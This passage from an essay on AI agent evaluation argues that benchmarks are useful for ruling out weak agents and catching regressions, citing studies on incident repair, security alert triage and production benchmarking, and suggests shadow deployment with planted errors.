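Defenders of benchmarks can answer that a test is worth running if it rules out bad agents and finds failures before customers do, even if it can't certify good ones. In February 2025, GPT-4o repaired none of ITBench's hard incidents in 100 runs. That was enough for a company to decide against letting GPT-4o repair such incidents alone, even without a study of production results.

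In a more recent example from security, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five ways of using language models to sort 1,247 alerts and examined how the agents investigated them. Agents often dismissed attack alerts after their searches returned no records. A redesigned agent always found some records before deciding on an attack alert. It missed far fewer attacks than the other five, though it still missed seven. The improvement may not hold for other attacks, but the test revealed the old flaw without the harm of a real break-in.

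Tests are also useful after deployment, because developers keep changing the agent. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) studied 574 runs of a benchmark for a data analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. When questions were chosen based on the agent's earlier answers, 200 of them, 38.5% of the usual number, were enough to estimate its full score to within about one point. In practice, the team used a simpler fixed selection. A check like this can catch an update that makes the agent much worse, even if nobody knows exactly how useful an agent with a given score is to users.

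This defence is sound as long as the test resembles the job and the company tests the whole system it plans to use. A model that scores low in a poor harness may still do well in a better one. Whether an agent is bad also depends on its role, as Meta's adviser shows.

A company can then measure the rest itself at modest cost. It can run the agent on live tickets for a few weeks, without letting it change anything, while staff handle the same tickets as usual. Comparing the results shows the agent's success rate and price per run on the company's own work. The company can then plant a few known errors among the agent's results, as Bono did, to see how many its reviewers catch.
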